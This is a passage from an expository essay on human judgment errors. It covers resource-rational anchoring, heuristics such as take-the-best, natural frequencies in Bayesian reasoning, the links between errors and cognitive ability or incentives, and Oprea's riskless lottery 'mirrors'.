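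Lieder and colleagues estimated how far people moved from their anchor towards the actual departure time:

| Charge for time | Charge for errors | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| No | Yes | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Yes | No | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people in both experiments moved furthest from their anchors when they lost points only for errors, and least when they lost points only for taking time. Also as expected, the average prediction was later when the supplied anchor was high (about 12 minutes after the scheduled time) than when it was low (about 10 minutes).

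The results are good evidence that people adjust their effort to the incentives, but weaker evidence that they put in the right amount. Someone who always did half as much thinking as they should would still do more of it when errors were penalized more heavily. The percentages can't settle whether the amount was right, because the buses' delays were partly random. Even a perfect predictor couldn't have moved all the way to the actual departure time, so some of the shortfall from 100% has nothing to do with stopping early. And a whole trial was worth at most one cent in the first experiment, so the participants' wish to finish may have mattered more than the points.

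Lieder and colleagues also tested only two penalties for time and two for error. They acknowledge that people might have been switching between a fast and a slow way of thinking, as Stanovich and Kahneman would expect, instead of gradually adjusting the number of steps.

Some psychologists doubt that people adjust from supplied anchors at all. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no evidence of adjustment in the standard version of the task. Lieder replies that adjustment is hard to detect when people know little about the quantity. His model supports this, but it also makes adjustment harder to rule out. If adjusting strains working memory, people with more of it should be less prone to anchoring, yet *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found no direct relation between anchoring and scores on cognitive tests. The study still favours insufficient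 adjustment overall. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve early stopping, in which people anchor because they give too much weight to their initial beliefs and too little to new evidence.

Theorists have extended the idea of sensible stopping to other biases. In a model described in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, people who take too few samples repeat their last prediction if they start from it, and stay near an outside number if they start from that. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* treats the availability bias, in which people overrate events that come easily to mind, as a way to focus on what matters most when there isn't time to consider everything. A driver may remember one crash better than thousands of uneventful trips, and it may be sensible to give the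 crash more thought. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) suggest similar explanations in *Resource-rational decision making* for why people judge options against a reference point, choose differently on different occasions, and repeat earlier choices.

### Whether a cost can explain anything

The bridge and tunnel example shows how easily an assumed cost can make a choice look rational. Tossing a coin is the best strategy if a sample costs more than 0.08. One sample is best if the cost is between about 0.017 and 0.08, and three are best if it is between about 0.011 and 0.017. So a driver who takes one sample looks rational if we suppose that a sample costs 0.05, and a driver who tosses a coin without taking a sample looks rational if we suppose that it costs 0.10. Unless someone measures the cost separately, evidence that people think too little can't count against the theory.

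Lieder's simulations are open to this objection. In an experiment he modelled, people moved 72% of the way to the right answer when they had to remember a string of eight letters at the same time, compared with 101% when they had nothing else to remember. The model came fairly close, with 83% and 102%, but only because Lieder estimated the penalty for each step of adjustment separately for the two groups. The estimates were 4.58% of the penalty for error for the people with letters to remember and 0.003% for the others, a difference of about 1,500 times. The penalty should surely be larger when the mind is busy, but nothing in the theory implies that it should be 1,500 times larger.

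The defence is strongest where theorists fixed their models' parameters in advance. Lieder estimated his parameters from one set of questions, then used them to predict the results of another experiment. In that experiment, people guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after seeing an anchor, which was the last three digits of their phone number plus 400. The model correctly predicted that estimates would rise steadily with the anchor, but it overestimated the effect of the highest anchors.

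The theory also led to a heuristic that psychologists hadn't noticed. Lieder and his colleagues had a computer search for the best strategy for choosing between bets with hidden payoffs, where looking at each payoff took effort. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the computer found that the best strategy was to look only at what each bet pays if the likely outcome happens, and take the first bet that pays enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a later experiment used this rule, specifically on the problems for which it was best. The theory therefore can't explain just any behavior, since it picked out one rule and the conditions for using it.

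Researchers can also use the theory to detect where people depart from the optimum. When people judged which way more dots were moving, for example, they gathered more evidence than they should have to earn the most points in the time available. This counts against the stronger claim that people reach the optimum, but also against the common complaint that they think too little. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took.

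### A method or a finding

Critics also complain that theorists slip from using resource rationality as a method to asserting it as a fact about people. The method begins with a problem people have to solve and a guess about what their minds can do and how much time and effort that takes. The researcher works out the best strategy under those limits, compares it with what people do, and revises the guess if the two don't match. Revising the guess until the model fits is a reasonable way to learn about mental limits, but it can't show that people are near the optimum, because the researcher assumed they were in order to find the limits. A limit found this way needs a test on new data before it can count as evidence.

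Lieder and Griffiths mostly keep to the modest version. They call resource rationality a methodological device and write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". Their procedure allows a researcher to conclude that people fall well short of resource rationality, after a reasonable attempt to model their limits. But in a 2020 summary of his work, Lieder goes further, saying that his findings refute the view that anchoring and availability show people to be fundamentally irrational. The bus experiments can't support a claim that strong, and the report on them ends by suggesting only that the bias "might be consistent with how people ought to reason".

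One can accept the method and reject the claim. A shopper who walks to the supermarket buys less than one who drives, which shows that shoppers take account of what they can carry, but not that they choose the best possible bag of shopping. Lieder's work fits this reading. He leads a research group that uses the theory to develop tools for improving how people think, which would make little sense if people couldn't do any better.

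### Deciding how much to think

Choosing the best strategy looks harder than solving the original problem. To find the best heuristic, a person would have to know how well each one does and how much effort it takes, and working that out also takes effort. They would then need to decide how much effort to spend on that, and so on without end. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the allocation of thought as a problem that requires "reasoning about reasoning itself". Older proposals to subtract the effort of deliberating from the value of a choice left out the effort of working out how much to deliberate.

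The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues avoided the problem by applying the standard to the program an agent runs, rather than to the agent's decisions about its own thinking. The best program is one that does at least as well as any other the same machine could run, whether or not the machine can work this out. Lieder and Griffiths take the same approach to people. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, so a person can use a heuristic without ever comparing it with the alternatives, just as a cyclist can balance without solving equations.

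Vul and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is less serious than it looks. They compared drivers who always take a fixed number of samples with drivers who stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The more flexible drivers earned only slightly more. If a crude habit such as "imagine one or two cases, then choose" earns almost as much, people don't need to work out the best amount of thought for each decision. However, the calculation covers choices between a few options with known payoffs, and the loss could be larger elsewhere.

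Lieder and Griffiths also concede that evolution and learning have limits. They don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, and they think people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. This weakens the claim most for decisions people rarely make. People choose a route or a sandwich hundreds of times and soon see the result, so they have a fair chance of learning a good rule. But they choose a pension only once or twice and may not learn for thirty years whether they chose well, and their ancestors never faced the same choice.

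## The view that good rules are used in the wrong setting

A rule that works well for choosing a commuting route may work badly for choosing a pension. Gigerenzer and two fellow psychologists, Peter Todd and Ralph Hertwig, think that many errors come from such mismatches between rule and setting, and that no heuristic is good or bad in itself. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of dogs, which catch a Frisbee by running so that they see it at a constant angle. This rule spares the dog from calculating where the Frisbee will land, but it would be useless for finding a buried bone. Gigerenzer calls the fit between a rule and its setting ecological rationality.

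Resource-rational theorists usually say that people who use a shortcut accept a slightly worse choice to save time and effort. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) reject the idea that heuristics are second-best in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*. If they are right, people can sometimes judge more accurately by ignoring information, even when thinking takes no time or effort.

### Deciding for one reason

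Their best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two towns has more people, when one can't look up the answer. The rule uses cues, which are facts that help predict the answer. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it distinguishes the two options. If someone knows ten pairs of towns in which only one town has a mainline station, and that town is the larger in eight of them, the station cue has a validity of 80%.

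A person using take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue for both options.
2. Compare the two values.
3. If they differ, stop and choose the option that the cue favours.
4. If they don't, go back to step 1 with the next most valid cue.

Suppose someone knows these facts about towns A and B:

| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football team | 90% | No | No |
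| Mainline station | 80% | Yes | No |
| University | 70% | No | Yes |
| Annual trade fair | 70% | No | Yes |

The football cue doesn't distinguish the towns, so the person moves on to the station and chooses A without considering the university or the trade fair. Someone who counted the cues would choose B, by two to one.

The better answer depends on how the cues are related. The station cue's validity of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. The other two cues each give odds of 7 to 3 in favour of B. If they are independent, their odds multiply to about 5.4 to 1, so B is more likely and stopping at the station cue was a mistake. But if nearly every university town also holds a trade fair, the second cue adds almost nothing to the first, the odds in favour of B stay near 2.3 to 1, and A is more likely. A is also more likely if the station cue has a validity of 90%, because odds of 9 to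 1 outweigh the other two cues even when they are independent. Take-the-best therefore suits settings in which each cue outweighs all the weaker ones together, or in which the cues largely give the same information.

### The contest with regression

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 sets of real data, on subjects that ranged from high-school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. Its main rival was multiple regression, a statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the known data and then adds all the cues up. They also tried Dawes's rule, which subtracts the number of cues against an option from the number in its favour, and a "minimalist" rule, which works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order. Hertwig and Todd (2003), in *More Is Not Always Better*, give the average results:

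| Strategy | Correct on new data | Correct on known data | Cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 73% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data used to fit it. On the part of each dataset that the researchers had held back, its accuracy fell by nine percentage points, below that of both take-the-best and Dawes's rule. The second test matters more because people want to judge cases whose answers they don't already know.

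Take-the-best leads by only a few points, and simplicity alone doesn't explain the lead, because the minimalist rule is even simpler and came last. The two rules differ only in the order of the cues, so take-the-best does well because it looks at the right cue first. The contest showed how well take-the-best can do, but not whether people use it.

### Why ignoring information can help

A method that fits known data very closely also fits the accidents in them, which statisticians call overfitting. Hertwig and Todd imagine someone who knows only how Florida voted in the 2000 American presidential election and has to predict the results in the other states. Some of what mattered in Florida, such as voters' incomes, matters elsewhere too. But a badly designed ballot paper in one county also affected the result, and a model that took account of it would do worse in the other 49 states.

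They analyse it by dividing a method's average error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here, in a narrower sense than in psychology, is the gap between the truth and the average prediction the method would make if it learned from many different samples. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

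Suppose a school's expected dropout rate is 20%. A flexible method predicts 14%, 20% and 26% after learning from three different samples. These predictions average 20%, so the bias is zero, but the variance is (36 + 0 + 36) ÷ 3 = 24. A simple method predicts 16%, 17% and 18%. Its predictions are always too low, with a bias of 3 points, but their variance is only about 0.7. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 24 for the flexible method and 9 + 0.7 = 9.7 for the simple one.

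This explains how a method can be wrong on average and still be the better choice. In *Model complexity*, Collins applies the same reasoning to models that weight every cue equally, which are biased but less affected than regression by chance variation in the sample.

If this explanation is right, simple rules should do best when there is little to learn from. Hertwig and Todd report a test in which QuickEst, a heuristic for estimating quantities, estimated the populations of German cities. It used an average of 2.3 of the eight available cues. When the methods had learned from a third of the cities or fewer, QuickEst's estimates were more accurate than regression's. With half the cities the two did about equally well, and with all of them regression did slightly better.

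### How limits could be useful

If ignoring information can improve judgment, a mind that can't take everything in may sometimes have an advantage. Hertwig and Todd asked Germans and Americans which of 50 leading American liberal arts colleges they had heard of. The Germans recognised 22% of them and the Americans 75%. The researchers then worked out how well each group would do at picking the higher-ranked of two colleges if they always chose the one they recognised, and guessed when they recognised both or neither. Someone who knows 11 of the 50 names recognises exactly one college in about 35% of pairs. For the Germans, the recognised college was the better one in 74% of such cases, so

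0.35 × 0.74 + 0.65 × 0.50 ≈ 0.58

The Americans would have been right only 54% of the time, because they recognised too many colleges for recognition to be much use. But this calculation leaves out everything else they knew about the colleges. Goldstein and Gigerenzer collected real answers by asking students at the University of Chicago which of two cities was larger. The median score was 71% for American cities and 73% for German ones. Surprisingly, the students did no worse on the cities they knew less about, but a gap of two points between different sets of questions is weak evidence that ignorance helped them.

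Missing knowledge is not a cognitive limit, since anyone can learn the names of colleges, but Hertwig and Todd make a similar argument about limited memory, based on work by the psychologist Yaakov Kareev. When two things are related, a small sample will more often than not make the relation look stronger than it is. Someone who can keep only a few cases in mind may therefore notice a real connection sooner. Kareev and his colleagues found that people with less working memory detected correlations faster and made better predictions from them. But small samples can also make unrelated things look connected, so a small memory is most useful when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

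Forgetting may help too. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata (2008), in *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits*, describe a computer model of memory whose exposure to German cities matched how often the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned them. The model judged which of two cities was larger by whether it recognised them, and it was most accurate at an intermediate rate of forgetting. With too little forgetting, it would recognise every city and could not use recognition to choose between them.

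Hertwig and Todd go further and suggest that simple rules may have come before the limits on our mental capacity. If these rules served our ancestors well, there would have been no selection pressure for more capacity than the rules needed. They call their account of what made simple rules advantageous speculative, and they warn against assuming that a small memory helps with every problem.

### Changing the format

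A person's rule can also fail because the information is in the wrong form. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the mind to a pocket calculator, which can multiply but would produce nonsense if someone typed in binary numbers. They argue that for most of history people learned about chances from one case after another, and that the mind works best with counts of such cases.

They imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who remembers that 8 people with a certain symptom had a disease and 95 did not. Those two numbers, the same as in the mammogram problem, are all she needs to estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease. She doesn't have to remember how rare the disease is, because the counts already reflect it. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

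In their experiment with Salzburg students, each student solved the 15 problems twice, a week apart, in different versions. Some versions gave probabilities and others gave counts. The long versions gave the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The short ones gave only how many people tested positive, and how many both tested positive and had the disease. These are the shares of answers that followed Bayes' rule:

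| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Counts | 46% | 50% |

Easier arithmetic can't be the whole explanation for why people do better with counts, though someone who blames cognitive limits could argue that it is. The short probability version of the mammogram problem needs only one division, 0.8 by 10.3, while the long version with counts needs an addition and then a division. Yet students who did both kinds of problem did much better with the counts.

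The counts also have to include the base rate. In a second study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 students some problems stated as percentages of people ("1% of women") and others stated as the probability for one person. The students reasoned by Bayes' rule in 60 of 540 answers to the first kind and 66 of 540 answers to the second. Describing groups of people did not help when the students still had to multiply the percentages.

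Later studies confirm that counts help, but most people usually still answer incorrectly. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 papers covering 9,611 participants in an analysis that Jacobs (2021) includes in *On the Significance of Information*. They estimate that in a study of the simplest design, 4% of people answer correctly with probabilities and 24% with counts (natural frequencies). A diagram or other visual aid raises either figure by 22 or 23 percentage points. With counts, the share of correct answers ranges from about 2% to 90% across studies, and the analysis leaves much of that variation unexplained. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, for example, medical students answered 7% of problems correctly with probabilities and 45% with counts.

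Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Supporters of the nested-sets account think any presentation will help if it makes clear how the groups fit inside one another. Diagrams help, which supports this account. But when studies kept this structure and replaced counts of people with "chances", such as 8 chances out of 1,000, an estimated 19% answered correctly, compared with 40% for counts. This suggests that counts have some advantage beyond showing the structure, though the estimates are imprecise. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that counts and diagrams work well together: 6% of answers were correct with probabilities in plain text, 22% with a probability diagram, 42% with counts in plain text, and 60% with a diagram of counts.

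### Objections

Ordinary regression may be too weak a benchmark for heuristics. Statisticians have long known that it overfits small samples, and their remedy, regularisation, pulls the weights towards a default value unless the data strongly support something else. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that regression and the heuristics are opposite ends of one scale. With no pull, the method is ordinary regression, and with an infinitely strong pull it makes the same choices as take-the-best or a simple count of cues, depending on the kind of pull. In all their simulations, a pull of intermediate strength performed best.

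So giving doubtful information less weight worked better than ignoring it. Parpart and her colleagues conclude that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple. Gigerenzer could accept the first point, since fit is central to his own account, but the result weakens the claim that throwing information away is an advantage in itself. The result matters most for what a computer should do, because nobody can run a regularised regression in their head. Take-the-best may still be among the best rules a person can use unaided.

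It is also unclear how people know which rule fits. Someone using take-the-best has to know the order of the cues and whether the rule suits the setting. In the example of the two towns, the same facts favoured A or B depending on whether universities and trade fairs tend to be found in the same towns, and a person who could work that out would hardly need a shortcut. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, suggest that people acquire a range of mental tools and learn through experience which to use, much as chess players and radiologists do. They propose this as a research programme and have not yet tested it. Learning from experience also works best where people find out whether they were right, which a doctor who refers a patient elsewhere may never do.

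Without an account of how people choose rules, researchers can explain any error after the fact as a mismatch between rule and setting. They can test the theory only if they say in advance which settings suit a rule. They have done this for take-the-best and for the hit-rate rule in medical tests, which goes badly wrong when a disease is rare, but not for most everyday decisions.

### Changing the rule or the setting

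On this view, errors come from a mismatch between a rule and its setting, not from limited minds or faulty rules alone. The same doctor, with the same memory and the same rule, can be right about a common disease and wrong about a rare one. Changing either the setting or the rule can fix the mismatch. A hospital can change the setting by printing on the report that 8 of every 103 women with this result have cancer. A doctor can change the rule by learning to turn percentages into counts, which some courses teach.

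A hospital can help every doctor who reads its report by redesigning it once, but it can't redesign the leaflets, newspapers and journals in which the same doctors will see percentages. A doctor who has learned the better rule can use it on all of them. Sometimes it may be necessary both to redesign the report and to teach the rule. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many people who were given counts turned them back into probabilities and tried to calculate with those.

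## Whether errors follow ability, stakes and complexity

A doctor may overestimate the chance of cancer after a positive test because they have a poor memory, are reluctant to make the effort, or use an unsuitable rule. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing more and less able people, raising the reward for a right answer, and varying how complicated the problem is.

### What each explanation predicts

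If a problem asks too much of people's memory or attention, those with more of either should do better, and a reward should make little difference to someone who is already doing all they can. If people could solve the problem but don't think it worth the effort, as resource-rational theorists suggest, a large enough reward should make them think harder and do better. People who have never learned the rule they need can still get the problem wrong however hard they try.

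| Why people err | Abler people | Higher stakes | A simpler problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lack the capacity | Err less | Help little | Helps |
| Thinking isn't worth the effort | Err less, if thinking is easier for them | Help | Helps |
| They stop thinking out of habit | Err almost as often | Help, if people notice that something is wrong | Helps little |
| They lack a rule | Err less only if they have learned more | Help little | Helps if it no longer needs the rule |
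| Their rule doesn't fit the problem | Err almost as often | Help little | Helps if it suits their rule |

The explanations' predictions overlap. Money should do little for someone who lacks either the capacity or the rule, so an experiment with rewards can't tell the two apart. Narrowing down the cause of any one error takes several kinds of evidence.

### Whether abler people err less

Stanovich and West gave American students a range of reasoning problems and compared the scores with the students' results on the SAT, a university entrance test. They first tested whether the errors were just lapses, which would not carry over from one kind of problem to another. But scores on the different problems correlated at about .25 to .40, so some students did fairly consistently better than others.

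They then used the SAT to look for cognitive limits. If students with greater ability get the right answer much more often, they reasoned, a lack of capacity may be what stops the others, and it would be unfair to hold everyone to the ideal standard. If ability makes no difference, capacity is probably not the obstacle, and the standard is a fair one for everybody. These are the correlations they found, all given as the link between higher SAT scores and fewer errors:

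| Problem | Correlation with SAT |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows when it clashes with what one believes | .41 to .47 |
| Choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule | .39 |
| Weighing a large survey against one friend's vivid story | .35 to .38 |
| Judging arguments without being swayed by one's own opinion | .36 to .37 |
| Judging from a table of counts whether two things are related | .24 |
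| Testing an idea by changing one thing at a time | .22 |
| Not blaming a decision more because a better outcome is easy to imagine | .21 |
| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | .17 |
| Knowing how reliable one's own answers are | Negligible |
| Not overestimating how many others share one's opinions | None |

The problems at the top of the table are the best candidates for a cognitive limit. In one of them, students judged whether "Whales walk" follows from "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals". It does, but seeing this requires setting aside the fact that whales don't walk. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that two measures have in common. In the first experiment, SAT scores account for about 22% of the differences on this task and about 3% of the differences in judging decisions by their outcomes. For Stanovich and West's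 combined score on seven of the tasks, the correlation with the SAT rose to .55, or about 30% of the differences. They concluded that limits matter moderately but are "far from absolute", because on each task some students of below-average ability for their university got the right answer.

Surprisingly, abler students tended to do worse on problems like the mammogram one. In one, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has just under a 2% chance of being ill, but students who said over 90% had higher SAT scores than those who said under 10%. Another problem involves a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%, but the abler students tended to rely on the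 witness and say more than 70%.

The abler students may have been right and the textbook wrong, since some philosophers have argued that base rates of this kind are irrelevant to an individual case. But many of the students scored as correct on the disease problem probably hadn't reasoned their way to a low answer. Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10% as correct, so a student who simply repeated the 5% from the question got credit. They also found that students with low answers made less use of statistics than the others on the problem about the survey and the friend. The abler students may have been following the wrong rule more carefully, in which case a lack of capacity can't have led them to it.

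In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues tested a broader group of 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. They took ten tests of mental ability and four of rationality, including Linda-type problems and the card task. Most did badly on the rationality tests. The average score was 2.3 out of 7 on the Linda-type problems and 0.7 out of 10 on the card task.

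People with higher ability again gave worse answers to problems about medical tests, so Burgoyne and colleagues left these out of their measure of rationality. They then estimated what the three remaining tests had in common, and did the same for the ability tests. The two estimates had a correlation of .54, which is strong but leaves more than two thirds of the differences in rationality unexplained.

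The ability tests included measures of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and of attention control. In one attention test, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and people have to look the other way at once to catch a letter that appears for a tenth of a second. Rationality correlated .44 with working memory and .49 with attention control. Among people with equal attention control, working memory was almost unrelated to rationality (.10, which could easily be chance). This suggests that being able to resist the first response that occurs to them matters more than how much people can hold in mind. That is close to Stanovich's account of how people fail to override an automatic answer.

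The evidence for attention in particular is fragile. Burgoyne and colleagues could not at first distinguish attention control from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, because the two correlated at .93. They separated the two only by dropping one of the four attention tests. A safer conclusion is that rationality is associated with a general ability to reason and concentrate.

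### What a correlation with ability can show

One weakness in Stanovich and West's inference is that abler people may do better because they have learned more rules. In most schools, the pupils who do well in general also know the most Latin grammar, but it doesn't follow that the others couldn't learn it. Similarly, someone who remembers a statistics course can use a rule they learned there, and probably also has a higher SAT score.

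Burgoyne and colleagues accept that learned rules may explain part of what their tests of rationality measure. They also mention a 2018 study in which Thompson and colleagues found that people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to get reasoning problems right with their first, intuitive answer. If greater capacity helped only by letting people think harder, it shouldn't have improved their intuitive answers. One explanation is that abler people have practised correct reasoning until it became automatic.

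A lack of correlation between ability and errors can also mislead. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, so scores would hardly vary with ability, even though people plainly fail because of a cognitive limit. Stanovich and West can reply that some students of modest ability succeeded on their problems. This reply is weaker for the disease problem, where some of the right answers may have been accidents. Stanovich and West also tested university students, who differ less in ability than people in general, so every correlation in their table is smaller than it would be in the whole population.

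The correlations are therefore strong evidence against lapses, and they make it hard to attribute overconfidence, or judging decisions by their outcomes, to a lack of capacity. But they don't show that capacity causes the errors that do vary with ability. To test that, researchers need to change something about the person's situation and see whether the errors change.

### A month's income for the right answer

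Economists have long suspected that people make mistakes in experiments because they have no reason to try. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford rewards as large as the stakes of real-life decisions. Each student first answered questions for a flat payment. They then answered a different kind of problem, and a right answer to a randomly chosen question earned them either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

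Two of the tasks came in two versions. One was a group of questions, including the mammogram problem, stated either in percentages or as counts with a diagram. The other was the card task, which had an abstract version about colours and numbers and a version set in a bar. In the bar version, four cards stand for four customers, with drink on one side and age on the other. The visible sides show beer, soda, 16 and 25, and the student has to find out whether anyone is breaking the rule that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 18. The correct answer is to turn over the beer and the 16. In the abstract version, people most often forget the card equivalent to the 16. The students also answered the bat-and-ball problem and another problem with a tempting wrong answer.

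| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, in a bar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

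Students offered the large bonus took about 40% longer on average, so they were trying harder. But they did statistically significantly better only on the bat-and-ball questions. Students with a month's income at stake spent more than seven minutes on a base-rate problem stated in percentages, and 92% still got it wrong. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results, who on average expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the small one.

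The finding is firmest for the two hardest tasks, base rates given as percentages and the abstract card task, where the results rule out an improvement of more than three or four percentage points. For base rates given as counts, the results are compatible with an improvement of up to 18 points, so money may have helped.

Students who spent an additional minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it. Their confidence was high, averaging 5.3 out of 7 for base rates and 6.2 for the cards, and a larger bonus hardly changed it. Enke and colleagues think that solving such problems depends on finding "the right way of looking at the problem", which more effort doesn't easily produce. The bat-and-ball problem is different because anyone who checks the first answer can see that it's wrong.

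Within the experiment, the presentation of the question mattered much more than a hundredfold increase in pay. Across all the payment levels, students solved 14% of the abstract card problems and 57% of those set in a bar. They solved 11% of the base-rate problems in percentages and 26% of those with counts and a diagram. The two card problems have the same logical structure, so the students who failed only the abstract one had the capacity to follow the logic, though they may have relied on what they already knew about bars.

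Enke and colleagues also gave students an obviously random number and then asked them to estimate quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. A number ten points higher raised the estimates by about five points, whether the bonus was large or small. This doesn't refute Lieder's theory that people adjust from an anchor for as long as the effort is worthwhile, although Enke and colleagues think it does. Lieder's model allows for money making no difference when people know very little about a quantity, and few students could have had much idea how long light takes to reach Jupiter. Incentives did matter in Lieder's bus experiment, where people had some relevant knowledge. Enke and colleagues' Nairobi results do count against the broader idea that most biases would go away if people had a good enough reason to think.

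### Less time and a busier mind

Burgoyne and colleagues cite several studies by Wim De Neys and others in which people did worse on reasoning problems when they had to do a second task that took up their attention. Memorising letters had a similar effect in the anchoring experiment that Lieder modelled. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation that attention helps people reason well, because the experimenters changed the amount of attention available.

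These results, however, explain only some of the errors. Suppose 40 people in 100 solve a problem when they can concentrate, and 30 solve it when they also have to remember a string of letters. The ten who fail only when they have to remember the letters needed their full attention. But the experiment doesn't show why the other 60 fail even without the letters.

For those 60, it is more useful to know what happens when people think for longer. Stanovich and West cite several studies from the 1990s in which people who had to take more time over a choice or give reasons for it became less likely to change it when the experimenter described the same options differently. The Nairobi students also had plenty of time but did not improve on most problems. The difference may be that people can notice an inconsistency in their own choices when they have to justify them, but can't work out what a base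 rate is for just by thinking longer about the number.

### Lotteries without the risk

Economists have developed complexity as an explanation furthest in the study of gambles. People typically overpay for a small chance of a prize and underpay for a large chance. They also pay too much to avoid a small chance of a loss and too little to avoid a likely one. They tend to refuse a fifty-fifty bet unless they could win considerably more than they could lose, which is known as loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes these patterns, and many economists have taken them to reflect how people feel about risk, which would make them matters of taste and not errors.

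In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) compared lotteries with versions that had no risk. He showed people 100 boxes, for example with $25 in 90 of them and nothing in the rest. The lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random. The riskless version, which he calls a mirror, paid the average of all the boxes, here 0.9 × $25 = $22.50. Someone who values this mirror at $18 has made a mistake, and dislike of risk can't explain it because the mirror has no risk.

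The main experiment had 184 online participants, who each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a series of sure amounts. They undervalued and overvalued the mirrors in nearly the same way as the lotteries. The pattern for likely and unlikely gains and losses was 97% as strong in the mirrors, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also tended to value the lotteries further from their average payoff (a correlation of .68). Only 14% of participants showed the usual pattern in the lotteries but not in the mirrors. If the pattern came from feelings about risk, all of them should have done so.

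Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing complicated things. He doesn't think arithmetic is the difficulty, because the results hardly changed when he used four boxes instead of 100 and, in some cases, round sums of $20. He suspects that people find it tiring to work out how to approach the question, so they make a rough guess. The pattern was stronger in people who answered quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions, or did badly on puzzles like the bat and ball. He leaves open whether guessing is a good choice once the effort of thinking is taken into account, so his results are compatible with resource rationality.

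He also tested higher stakes, in a version with university students, more training and five times the payment. The pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong in the mirrors. Because the participants, training and payment all changed together, we can't tell whether the higher payment caused the weakening.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Some of Oprea's participants may not have understood what they were valuing. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the questions that checked their understanding of the payments. Uri Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that among the other 25%, the median value for the mirrors was exactly right, while the median values for the lotteries fitted prospect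 theory.

Simonsohn also looked for answers that make no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance. About 3% of participants gave such answers in earlier studies, compared with 21% in Oprea's. Careless answers alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 (worth $2.50) and too little for a 90% chance (worth $22.50). People who answer carelessly will probably do so for both lotteries and mirrors, which could explain why errors on the two are correlated.

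Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants, not screen them. Participants had to retry each question until they got it right, and they made fewer errors as they went. He also shows that even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of their valuation errors were in that direction, and errors on mirrors were still associated with similar valuations of lotteries.

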